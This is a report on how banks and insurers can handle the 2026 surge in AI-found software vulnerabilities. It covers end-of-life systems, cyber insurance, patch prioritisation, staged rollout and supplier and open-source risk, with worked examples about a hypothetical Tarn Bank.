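A vulnerability in an end-of-life system usually stays open until the firm retires the system. Until recently, obscurity gave many old systems some protection, since few attackers would spend weeks studying a twenty-year-old program that only a handful of banks still use. An AI model can do that work cheaply, so ten years without an attack is much weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

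A firm can work through the decision in three steps:

1. **List the systems.** The list should include any system that will lose support during the budget period, as well as those that already have. For each one, the firm records an owner, the date support ends and whether anyone can reach it from the internet. Asset records are rarely complete, so staff should also scan the network for systems that nobody wrote down.
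2. **Link each system to an important business service.** The firm's operational resilience map should show most of the links. If a system supports no important service, staff still need to check whether an attacker could use it to get to one that does.
3. **Choose what to do.** The firm can replace the system, isolate it, or accept the risk until a set date.

Replacement removes the problem but is slow and expensive, and the switch to the new system can cause an outage. Isolation means removing all of the old system's connections except the few it needs. It is usually quicker and cheaper, but the vulnerabilities remain, and it does not work for a system that has to accept connections from the public. Some makers sell extra years of patches, which can give a firm more time to do either.

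Accepting the risk is a legitimate choice if a named person makes it, gives a reason and sets an end date. The date matters because without one the firm is carrying on as before. That person should also say what would end the acceptance early, such as the publication of an exploit for the system.

Tarn moved its ledger to a supported operating system after the resilience rehearsal. It has three other end-of-life systems and £2 million to spend on them this year.

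| System | What depends on it | Proposed action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing payments system | Customers' payments, with a 12-hour tolerance | Replace | £1.6m |
| Settlement system | Completing the bank's sales of government bonds | Isolate | £0.3m |
| Staff records system | No important business service | Isolate | £0.2m |

The total is £2.1 million, so Tarn has to delay work on one system. Delaying staff records would cut spending to £1.9 million, while delaying settlement would cut it to £1.8 million but leave a weakness in the system Tarn would use to raise cash. If customers withdrew a tenth of their deposits after an attack, Tarn would need to sell bonds quickly, and an attacker who had also reached the settlement system could prevent those sales.

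If Tarn delays replacing the payments system, it leaves exposed the only one of the three systems that anyone on the internet can reach. It spends £0.5 million on the other two and keeps £1.5 million, which is £100,000 less than a new payments system would cost. This option is tempting for a manager who wants quick results, because it deals with two of the three systems and leaves most of the money unspent.

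Tarn's board chooses payments and settlement. It accepts the risk on staff records until 30 September 2027, three months into the next budget year. The staff records system holds employees' home addresses and bank details, so waiting could still hurt people. The board makes the acceptance conditional on two cheap measures: staff delete the records of people who left long ago, and engineers confirm that the system has no route to payments or settlement.

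The order of the work matters too. The new payments system will take ten months to build and test, and the old one will keep serving customers until then, so approving the £1.6 million does not immediately reduce the risk. Tarn therefore spends the remaining £100,000 on a filter that blocks suspicious requests to the old system. It isolates the settlement system first, so that an overrun on the payments project cannot use up the money for that work.

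If money is the only obstacle, Tarn should probably find another £200,000 and isolate the staff records system as well. However, firms in the FCA's review reported pressure on engineers and on their processes for making changes, and Tarn may have only one team that understands these old systems. The statement refers to "investment and resourcing decisions", and a larger budget will not help much if the same four engineers have to do all the work.

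### What cyber insurance pays for

The authorities ask firms to consider whether they have appropriate insurance, but don't say what would be appropriate. A typical cyber policy covers the firm's own costs after an attack and claims others make against it. Its own costs include investigators, lawyers, letters to affected customers, restoring data and some of the income lost while systems are down. Some policies also cover ransom payments where these are lawful. Money stolen from accounts often needs a separate crime policy.

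Several common exclusions and limits matter for the attacks that the authorities describe:

- **State-backed attacks.** Most policies exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Working out who was behind an attack can take months.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Many insurers will not pay for losses from a general failure of power, telephone or internet services.
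- **Poor upkeep.** Some insurers refuse or reduce payment when the attacker got in through unsupported software or a vulnerability the firm had left open for too long.
- **Improvements.** The insurer may pay to restore the old system but not to buy a better one.
- **Fines.** FCA rules bar firms from insuring themselves against the FCA's own fines.

The exclusion for poor upkeep means Tarn could be uninsured for the risk its board has accepted. The bank also has to describe its systems fairly when it buys the policy. If it states on the application form that every system has support when the staff records system does not, the insurer may pay less or nothing.

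Even a valid insurance claim does not restore payment services. Suppose Tarn's policy covers lost income only after a 10-hour waiting period, and the bank loses £30,000 an hour during an outage. In the rehearsal with three ways in, Tarn needed 15 hours to recover, so it could claim £150,000 for the last five hours. It would still have exceeded its 12-hour tolerance by three hours, and some customers would have missed their rent payments. The insurer might not pay for months, too late to help if the bank needed £600 million that week to repay departing depositors.

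Insurance can speed up recovery a little, because many insurers keep investigators on call for their customers. But in the FPC's worst case, many firms would need the same investigators in the same week. Tarn should find out beforehand whether it may hire its own experts without the insurer's consent, and whether the policy covers a service the bank shuts down as a precaution.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a board meeting

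Financial News reports that, in the November 2026 AI practices, the regulators treat cyber risk as a central business matter for which a firm's leaders are responsible. They also warn that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a vulnerability within hours or days, instead of the weeks or months it used to take. Tarn's board meets every two months, so if only the board can approve a serious interruption to payments, an attack may be over before the board can consider one.

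The FCA's review suggests that firms consider whether their governance and escalation routes are responsive enough. A board can make difficult decisions in advance and authorise a named manager to apply them.

Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, reports that in October 2026 security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. Both options can interrupt a service, and a firm that had never discussed who could order an interruption would have had to decide who could that day.

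Suppose Tarn learns on a Friday afternoon of a critical vulnerability in its payments system. The filter does not block it, but Tarn has paid for extra support and the maker has a patch. Installing the patch now would stop payments for three hours overnight. Waiting for the next planned maintenance would leave the system vulnerable for nine days, and an attack in that time could stop payments for 15 hours. Counting only hours of lost service, Tarn should install the patch now if the chance of an attack within the nine days is above 20%, because 20% of 15 hours is three hours.

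The real threshold is much lower. Most customers would sleep through the three-hour interruption, which would be well within the bank's tolerance, but a 15-hour outage would exceed it. An attacker might also copy customer records, which no later repair can undo. Tarn's board therefore allows the technology officer to stop payments overnight for up to four hours if a critical vulnerability is reachable from the internet and an exploit exists or seems likely soon. The officer must have a tested way to reverse the patch, because a faulty patch could extend the outage to a day.

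A board can undermine its own rule through the targets it sets. A target of 99.99% availability allows only about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so the three-hour interruption would breach it. If the technology officer's bonus depends on that target, the officer has a personal reason to risk waiting nine days. Tarn's board can fix this by reporting planned security interruptions separately.

### Evidence that controls will work

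According to Financial News, the November 2026 AI practices also say that boards should seek assurance that controls will work during incidents, not only that they are well designed. This is probably the practices' most useful advice for directors, who mostly see evidence about design.

For example, Tarn's policy is to copy its ledger every night to a separate store. An auditor reads the policy, confirms that the copies exist and reports that the control is sound. A tester posing as an intruder with a stolen administrator's password then finds that the password can delete both the ledger and its copies. The bank's backup is well designed for a disk failure but gives almost no protection against someone who wants to destroy the data.

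Directors can get better evidence by asking for the result of the last realistic test, including what failed and whether anyone has retested it. A run of perfect results should make them suspicious, because staff may have chosen tests they knew they would pass.

### Reports that hide the exposure

In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, reported by Financial News, 64% of respondents said frontier AI had increased management attention to vulnerability management and patching more than to any other area. That attention may achieve little if directors receive the wrong figures.

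Suppose Tarn's managers tell the board that staff installed 4,200 patches this quarter, up 40% from 3,000. The table adds two figures that the managers left out. For simplicity, each patch in this example fixes one vulnerability, and Tarn began last quarter with 900 open vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities found | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Patches installed | 3,000 | 4,200 |
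| Vulnerabilities still open at the end | 1,500 | 3,300 |

The number of open vulnerabilities more than doubled even though staff worked much harder. That total can also be misleading, because 3,000 minor flaws on isolated machines may matter less than one on the payments system. The directors would learn more from the number of exploitable vulnerabilities on systems behind important business services, how many of those an attacker could reach from the internet, and how long the oldest has been open. They should also ask whether anyone checked that the fixes worked. The FCA lists "evidence of closure" as a possible bottleneck for firms.

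Patch counts can also miss end-of-life systems, because suppliers no longer issue patches for them. Tarn could truthfully report that it had installed every available patch while its most dangerous system remained open to attack. The board needs a separate list of these systems that shows who owns each one, when the acceptance of its risk ends and how often the board has extended that date. After a third extension, the directors should ask whether anyone still intends to isolate the system.

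## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster

The authorities' one-sentence request on vulnerabilities probably creates more daily work than any other in the statement. Staff have to triage new findings by discarding false alarms and sending real ones to whoever runs the affected system. They also have to prioritise the findings, assess what an attacker could do with each one, and remediate it by removing the vulnerability or making it useless to an attacker.

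Firms should be able to do all this "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", according to the FCA's website. A bank can manage one of these without the others. It may fix one well-known vulnerability over a weekend by calling in half its IT department, but have no way to fix forty. Frequency matters because patches wait for the next round of updates. If a bank installs patches monthly, the average patch waits about 15 days, however efficiently staff install it. With weekly rounds, the average wait is three and a half days.

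The FCA's review of how firms use frontier AI, which A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) covered on 2 September, contains the regulator's clearest warning that AI may reveal more flaws than firms can handle. The first theme in the FCA's summary is that discovery is speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond. Firms said that experts often discounted a large share of the models' findings, but that the remaining genuine vulnerabilities could still put "considerable pressure" on engineers. These firms have tried the tools, but the FCA published no figures on the size of their backlogs, so the evidence is limited to their own accounts.

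### From inventory to check

Suppose the maker of the software behind Tarn Bank's customer login page announces a critical vulnerability at 9 a.m. on a Monday and releases a patch. Tarn's staff need seven steps to deal with it:

1. **Inventory.** Tarn needs a list of its machines and the software on each. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, puts this first in its advice on patching, because nobody can patch a system they don't know about. Tarn's list shows the login software on six servers. A scan of the network finds a seventh, which a project team set up for testing two years ago and forgot.
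2. **Discovery.** This time Tarn learns of the vulnerability from the maker. In other cases a scanner, a hired tester or an AI tool might find it first. A public patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker changed.
3. **Ranking.** Staff put the login page ahead of 200 other findings, because anyone on the internet can reach it and customers need it to make payments.
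4. **Fix or workaround.** The patch is the fix. Until Tarn can install it, engineers switch off the "remember this device" feature, which contains the faulty code. Customers find this annoying but can still log in. If the maker had not yet written a patch, a workaround would be Tarn's only option.
5. **Test.** Engineers install the patch on a copy of the login system. They check that customers can log in, that the fraud-screening service still receives its data, and that they can return to the old version.
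6. **Release.** Tarn patches one server, watches it for an hour and then patches the other five. It switches off the forgotten seventh.
7. **Check.** A second scan shows that one server has the patch but has not restarted, so it is still running the old code. Staff also search the login records from before the patch, because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already got in.

Busy teams tend to skimp on the inventory and the check because neither fixes anything directly. Without them, Tarn would have closed the job with two of its seven servers still vulnerable.

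### Deciding what to fix first

Many firms rank vulnerabilities by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each one from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker would reach it, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly the attack could affect the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. Firms usually rely on the published score, which doesn't account for where they use the software.

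The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model and data on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The estimates are updated daily. A third aid is a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue from the US cyber security agency CISA.

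None of these shows how much harm a bank would suffer. To work that out, the bank needs its own operational resilience map, which links each system to an important business service.

| Ranking aid | What it tells a firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS) | How serious the flaw is in technical terms | Gives no sign of whether attackers will use it |
| Predicted exploitation (EPSS) | How likely an attack is in the next 30 days | Relies on past attacks, and covers only publicly recorded flaws |
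| Known exploitation (KEV) | That attackers have already used the flaw | Comes too late for the first victims, and misses attacks nobody noticed |
| Service affected | How much harm an attack would do to the firm and its customers | Only as good as the firm's own map |

FIRST, the international body that maintains both scoring systems, compared them using data from October 2023. A firm that fixed every vulnerability with a severity of 7 or more would have fixed 57% of all vulnerabilities, including 82% of those that attackers exploited that month. A firm that fixed every vulnerability with a predicted chance of exploitation of 10% or more would have fixed under 3% of the total, including 63% of those exploited. Prediction was far more efficient, but it missed more than a third of the exploited vulnerabilities, too many for a bank to rely on it alone. The comparison also predates AI models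 that can write exploits cheaply.

The US government has also replaced severity scores with a ranking by risk, in a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, described by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. The directive binds US federal agencies, not UK banks, but its reasoning applies to both.

Tarn's next four findings show how much the order can change:

| Location of the flaw | Severity | Predicted exploitation | Known exploitation | What an attacker could reach |
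|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document converter | 9.8 | 1% | No | One training laptop with no network connection |
| Payment-approval program, written by Tarn | 7.5 (Tarn's estimate) | No estimate | No record | Payments, from inside the network |
| Website's payment form | 6.8 | 35% | Yes | Payments and customer records, from the internet |
| Staff directory | 4.3 | 2% | No | Staff names and roles, from inside the network |

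If Tarn prioritised fixes by severity, it would start with a laptop of little importance and fix the payment form third. Every other aid puts the payment form first.

The payment-approval program is harder to prioritize. Nobody outside Tarn uses it, so its flaw has no public record, and neither EPSS nor KEV can cover it. Tarn should treat the gaps in the table as missing information, not as a sign of low risk. These gaps will become more common as firms use AI to search their own code.

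Leaving the flaw in the staff directory unfixed could be dangerous, even though it looks like the less serious of the two. Suppose the flaw in the payment-approval program lets anyone inside the network approve a payment if they know the account name of an employee with that power. An intruder who has got into the network could find the name through the directory flaw, then use the payment flaw to send money out of the bank.

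Firms in the FCA's review reported that frontier AI models can combine several lower-rated flaws in one attack, which security specialists call chaining. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a warning that minor vulnerabilities could together do as much harm as a critical one had already come up in FCA discussions with industry in 2024. But human testers rarely had time to try thousands of combinations.

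Chaining can also help the defender, who needs to fix only one of the vulnerabilities to stop the attack. Tarn can fix the staff directory the same evening, since no payment depends on it, and take longer to test the change to the payment-approval program. Fixing the directory is only a temporary defence, because an intruder may find the account names somewhere else.

Over-rating vulnerabilities exhausts the people who have to fix them, according to Slaughter and May's account of the same FCA discussions. It also defeats the purpose of ranking, because if a cautious manager rates 80 of Tarn's 200 findings as critical, the engineers still won't know where to start.

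Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* notes that the NCSC recommends Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation (SSVC). SSVC is a decision tree in which staff answer a few questions about each flaw, such as whether anyone is exploiting it, how exposed the system is and what harm an attack would do. The answers lead to one of four decisions: act immediately, act before the next planned round of updates, wait for that round, or leave the flaw for now. This suits a bank better than adding scores together, because each result is an instruction and a supervisor can see how staff reached it.

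### The volume of vulnerabilities in 2026

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so a bank that uses Windows did not have to install each fix separately, but it did have to test much larger bundles.

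Clubic also reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that VulnCheck says has hardly moved. This matters when findings arrive faster than staff can fix them. A hypothetical insurer that starts with no backlog, can fix 300 findings a week and receives 400 new ones would have 1,200 unfixed after twelve weeks. If arrivals doubled to 800 a week, it would have 6,000, five times as many.

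In those twelve weeks the insurer receives 9,600 findings. If each is a different vulnerability and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, the ones that matter most are the 134 or so that are exploited. The insurer can't know in advance which 134, so it has to fix a larger group that contains them. A well-chosen 15% would be 1,440 findings, or 120 a week, well within its capacity of 300.

The calculation depends heavily on how well the 15% is chosen. If the insurer picked 15% at random, it would catch about 20 of the 134. A ranking good enough to catch nine in ten would still miss about 13, and an attacker might need only one of those. Most of the 1,440 fixes would also turn out to be unnecessary. The insurer should therefore use its other 180 fixes a week on the rest of the list instead of counting them as a saving.

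The 1.4% may not apply to this insurer. VulnCheck's figure covers every kind of recorded software, including much that no insurer runs, whereas financial firms use many of the remote-access and login products that attackers prefer. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Flaws in the insurer's own programs have no public record, so the figure excludes them. Real findings also overlap, because one vulnerability on 500 laptops produces 500 findings that a single update may fix.

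If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a total of 100,000 would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. The share could also rise, because AI makes exploits easier to write and attackers may start to use flaws they would once have ignored. At 5%, the insurer would have 480 dangerous findings to catch in twelve weeks instead of 134. As of early November, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of new flaws. Financial News reported that firms told the FCA about more cyber incidents in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, but that count doesn't show how many began with an unpatched flaw.

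Staff time is a further limit. If an expert takes 20 minutes to confirm that a finding is real and decide who should fix it, 800 findings take about 267 hours, a full working week for seven people. The insurer might be able to write or obtain 400 fixes a week but test only 300. Hiring more engineers would then lengthen the queue for testing. The insurer can quite safely automate some of the triage, such as matching new vulnerabilities to its inventory and looking up their scores.

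### What the NCSC advises

The NCSC expected a surge in patches before it arrived. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, explains in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that organisations have built up "technical debt", a backlog of technical problems caused by putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people with AI can now exploit that debt quickly and on a large scale. He expected a "forced correction", in which software makers would use AI to quickly find years' worth of old flaws and release the patches close together.

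The NCSC's main advice, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, is to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where possible, and prepare for more frequent patching. The agency also warned that organisations may have to give up some older technology that they cannot secure. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* adds that they should "update by default" and patch even faster when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

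In many banks, an engineer must justify each patch before installing it. Under the NCSC's policy of updating by default, the bank installs the patch unless somebody gives a good reason to wait. Most updates then need no meeting, and staff can discuss the few that could cause trouble.

Official deadlines for installing security updates have varied, and those for the most exposed systems have become much shorter. The technology news site The Stack describes the NCSC's older guidance on routine updates. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's counterpart to the NCSC's parent agency, sets a shorter deadline for the most dangerous flaws. Adkins's *How quickly should you install security updates?* compares the NCSC's position in December 2026 with Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme for basic security.

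| Guidance | Deadline |
|---|---|
| NCSC, older guidance | 5 days for internet-facing services, a week for operating systems and applications |
| Cyber Essentials | 14 days for critical and high-risk fixes |
| Australian Signals Directorate, online services | 48 hours if the maker rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, otherwise two weeks |
| NCSC, December 2026 | Hours for internet-facing systems |

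In practice, organisations are much slower. Heaton cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. About 31% of breaches in the report began with an exploited vulnerability, putting exploitation ahead of stolen passwords for the first time. Most breaches still began in some other way, so even a bank that patched perfectly would need other defences.

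Heaton also quotes an estimate from the security company Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure of a vulnerability to its exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. The fall is so large that Checkmarx's counting method probably explains part of it. The Australian agency already assumed that attackers would have working code for a flaw in an online service within 48 hours, and sometimes within 24. AI has therefore shortened the already short time firms have to fix internet-facing systems.

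No bank can patch everything within hours, and the NCSC does not ask for that. If Tarn has 3,000 machines and only 60 face the internet, it can keep a team ready to patch those 60 within hours and patch the others within a few days. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC's December post responding to AISI's Zero Energy result contains no new advice. The NCSC wants organisations to carry out the existing advice faster, and thinks any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

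Slaughter and May report that firms in the 2024 discussions fixed critical vulnerabilities sooner when they treated them as if they were already incidents, for example by putting everyone who had to act in one "war room". A security analyst can then ask the payments team a question across the table instead of sending a request that sits unread until morning. A firm can't work like this every day, which is another reason to keep the critical category small.

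### Exposure management and hot patching

In the November 2026 AI practices, the regulators encourage firms to move from periodic patching to exposure management. This means continuously looking for, and systematically dealing with, anything an attacker could use, including software flaws, wrong settings and excess access. Firms should start with the systems outsiders can reach and work inwards, as Financial News explains.

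For example, a Tarn employee sets up an online folder to share documents with an auditor and accidentally lets anyone on the internet open it. The software is up to date and no patch would fix the mistake, so a scanner that only compares version numbers finds nothing wrong. If Tarn checks its settings every three months and the mistake happens the day after a check, customers' documents could stay public for nearly 90 days. Continuous monitoring might find the folder within an hour, and restricting access to it takes a minute.

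Exposure management will make a firm's list of findings longer, at least at first, so a bank already behind on patches may reasonably hesitate to look for more problems. But many of the new findings are easy to fix, because the bank can correct a setting itself without waiting for a supplier. It should still test changes to access, since removing permissions that look unnecessary can stop an undocumented overnight payment job.

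The regulators also encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially hot patching, which they define as automatic patching without disruption to the service. A normal update replaces files on disk and takes effect only after the program restarts, whereas a hot patch changes the code in memory while the program is running. With a hot patch, Tarn could fix a login server at midday without disconnecting anyone.

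Hot patching removes one of the main reasons for delay, but only for software whose maker supports it. Microsoft's version for Windows servers still needs a planned restart roughly every three months, and some fixes change too much of a program to be applied while it runs. Like any patch, a hot patch can be faulty, and because nobody has to schedule an interruption, it may reach every server before staff notice a problem.

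### When the fix causes the outage

The authorities ask firms to speed up "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". For example, if 0.5% of changes go wrong and a firm makes 800 a week, it should expect four disruptions a week. Most will be minor, such as a printer that stops working. But if one in twenty stops an important business service, the firm will cause itself a serious outage every five weeks on average. The failure rate may also rise if tired staff cut testing short, and at 1% the firm should expect eight disruptions a week.

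Good ranking reduces this risk too, because the firm can make the less urgent changes at a pace its testers can manage. At the same failure rate, 120 urgent changes a week cause a disruption about every 12 days. The firm can also combine several patches in one change to reduce interruptions, though engineers then have more patches to check when something breaks.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad patch. Tarn has 2,000 staff laptops and sends each update to 20 of them first, then to 200, then to the rest. If a patch stops laptops from starting, it breaks only 20 of them instead of 2,000. For payments, Tarn can patch one server and route one payment in twenty through it for an hour, while the other servers handle the rest.

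Patching in stages leaves the last machines vulnerable for longer. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Tarn can shorten the pause between stages from a day to half an hour. That is still long enough to catch a patch that crashes everything, but not a fault that appears only under payday load. The systems that most need a quick patch also tend to be those where a fault would hurt customers most, so Tarn gets more from a good test copy of its payments system than from one of its staff directory.

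Rollback means returning to the version that worked. Engineers need to have practised it, because a patch may convert stored data into a form that the old version can't read. Rolling back also restores the vulnerability, so Tarn should keep its workaround in place until it is confident in the patch.

The best-known failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when the US company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security software that watches computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already received it crashed whenever they started, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

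The faulty file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic checks, and the company sent it to all customers at once. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind on Falcon itself, but that setting did not apply to this type of update, which told Falcon what to look for. CrowdStrike later began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over them.

A bank that turns on automatic updates relies on the supplier's testing instead of its own. That is often sensible, because a large software maker can usually test a browser update better than a mid-sized bank can. But the bank should find out which updates bypass its own staged rollout, and whether it could restart its payments servers by hand if one of those updates failed. The CrowdStrike outage is a poor argument for slow patching in general, because CrowdStrike skipped staged rollout, and a first stage lasting an hour would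 probably have exposed the fault.

### Where the time goes

A firm can check whether it is fast enough by looking at the dates on one real patch. According to Tarn's records, the maker released a patch for the login page at 9 a.m. on Monday. Staff had ranked it by 3 p.m. and finished testing at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The committee that approves changes met at 4 p.m. on Thursday, and engineers finished the installation at 11 p.m. that night.

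The whole process took 86 hours. For 46 of them, a tested patch was waiting for a meeting, a delay that more engineers would not have shortened. Tarn lets the manager on call approve tested patches for internet-facing systems, and the committee reviews them afterwards.

Rehearsing one patch doesn't show whether the bank can handle many at once, so Tarn also rehearses a week in which twelve urgent patches for its payments system arrive together. Each needs six hours on the bank's only test copy of that system, for a total of 72 hours. Even if staff test for 12 hours a day, they will need six days to finish. A second copy would cut that to three days, provided Tarn has enough staff who know the payments system to run both copies at once.

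## Managing suppliers and open-source software

The statement's third area covers dependence on suppliers and open-source software. Tarn can install a patch only after somebody has written it, and for most of the bank's software, that person works for another company or is an unpaid volunteer.

The authorities want firms to know which outside applications, libraries and services they have in their networks, and to monitor and manage them. They also want firms to be ready to fix what the FCA's version calls "vulnerabilities identified by third parties at scale". This could mean that a supplier finds flaws in its own product and sends Tarn twenty patches in a week, or that a stranger with an AI model finds twenty flaws in a program Tarn wrote itself. The authorities don't say which they mean, so a firm should prepare for both. In either case Tarn needs the patching capacity described in the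 previous section, and in the second it also needs a way to receive the reports.

### The supplier register

Most firms already keep a list of suppliers so they can pay them. Tarn's finance department lists 120, sorted by annual spending, but spending is a poor guide to risk. Tarn pays £9,000 a year for the program that receives payroll files from business customers, far less than it pays for office cleaning, yet 400 businesses can't pay their staff in the usual way without that program.

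A useful register links each supplier to the important business services that depend on it, using the firm's operational resilience map. For each supplier, Tarn also records what data it holds, whether it can log in to the bank's network, whom to call out of hours, how long Tarn could manage without it, and which other companies it relies on. The last item is the hardest to fill in but can be the most revealing, because five suppliers that look independent may all run on the same cloud provider.

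The register goes out of date quickly. A marketing team can sign up for an online tool with a company card and upload customer records the same afternoon. Tarn can catch some of these cases by comparing the register with card payments and with the outside addresses its computers contact.

Some of this will become mandatory on 18 March 2027, when rules that the regulators finalised in March 2026 take effect. The firms covered will have to keep a register of their material third-party arrangements, roughly those whose failure could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. They will have to submit the register every year and notify the regulators when they enter into a new material arrangement or significantly change an existing one. The rules cover more than outsourcing, in which a supplier does work that the firm would otherwise do itself, so a program that Tarn buys and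 runs on its own servers can count. The regulators will also be able to use the registers to see which suppliers firms share, which no single firm can see for itself.

### Software bills of materials

A supplier register shows whose products a firm uses but not what is inside them. Most products contain libraries, many of them open-source, and those libraries use other libraries. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions in a format that a computer can search.

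The value of such a list became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record their activity. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a single line of text. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often inside another component, and many firms spent weeks asking suppliers whether their products were affected.

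Suppose Tarn has no SBOMs and emails all 120 suppliers about a flawed library. If 70% reply within a week, 36 still haven't replied. If 15% of suppliers have the library in their products, about five of those 36 do, and Tarn doesn't know which. With SBOMs on file, staff can search for the library's name in minutes.

An SBOM can become wrong each time the product has a new release. Companies that run software on their own servers often don't provide one, even though Tarn depends on that software just as much. An SBOM also shows that a product contains a component, but not whether the product uses the faulty part of it, so some suppliers publish a separate notice about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in their product.

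An SBOM also does not reveal sabotage. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that had been maintained largely by one volunteer. An SBOM would have listed the sabotaged version like any other component.

### Contract terms

Many contracts oblige a supplier to report security problems "promptly" and to fix them with "reasonable efforts". Tarn can't plan around either phrase. When contracts come up for renewal, it asks for terms like these:

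| Subject | Tarn's term |
|---|---|
| Notice | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, even if no patch exists yet |
| Patches | Within 48 hours for a critical flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, and within 14 days for other serious flaws |
| Workarounds | Instructions for limiting the danger until the patch is ready |
| Components | An up-to-date SBOM with every release |
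| Subcontractors | The same notice period for flaws in services that the supplier buys from others |
| Leaving | The right to end the contract after repeated missed deadlines, with Tarn's data returned in a usable format |

Under the first term, the time limit for giving notice runs from when the supplier learns of the attacks. If it ran only from when the supplier had "confirmed" the problem, a long investigation could delay the notice for weeks.

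A mid-sized bank like Tarn can often get such terms from a small software company, but a global cloud provider will probably offer only its standard contract. The small company, though, may agree to a 48-hour deadline without having enough engineers to meet it. Tarn should ask when the company last released an urgent patch and how long that took.

Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, and the volunteers who maintain a library have no obligations to Tarn. If the bank depends heavily on a library, it can pay a company to support it, have its own programmers contribute fixes, or give the maintainers money, all of which cost less than writing a replacement.

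### A channel for outside reports

A researcher who finds a flaw in Tarn's website needs to know where to report it. Without an obvious address, the report may go to the customer complaints team, which is busy with other messages and won't understand it. Tarn can publish a security contact in a standard text file on its website, along with a policy that says what researchers may test and how soon they can expect a reply. The policy should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow it, because some will otherwise stay silent for fear of prosecution under the UK's computer misuse law.

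AI makes it more likely that firms will have to handle vulnerability reports "at scale", as the statement asks. If a researcher sends 300 findings one morning, Tarn may have 100 hours of checking to do before it can fix anything. It can shorten this by asking reporters for steps that reproduce each flaw, merging duplicates automatically and starting with reports about systems that support important business services. Some reports will be bad, but Tarn can't safely discard one just because an AI model wrote it.

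### What AI has found in open-source code

The best public figures on AI-found flaws come from Anthropic, which has used Claude Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects by 22 May 2026. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) relayed the company's first counts of reports and patches to an open-source security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has kept updating the dashboard since. The May figure for confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

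| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

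By November, the outside security firms that review the findings for Anthropic had confirmed 94% of those they examined as real. That figure overstates the share of useful discoveries because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers may choose not to fix. The model was less reliable at judging severity. Of 1,752 findings in May that it had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as deserving the rating. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

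In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually have before the finder publishes details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

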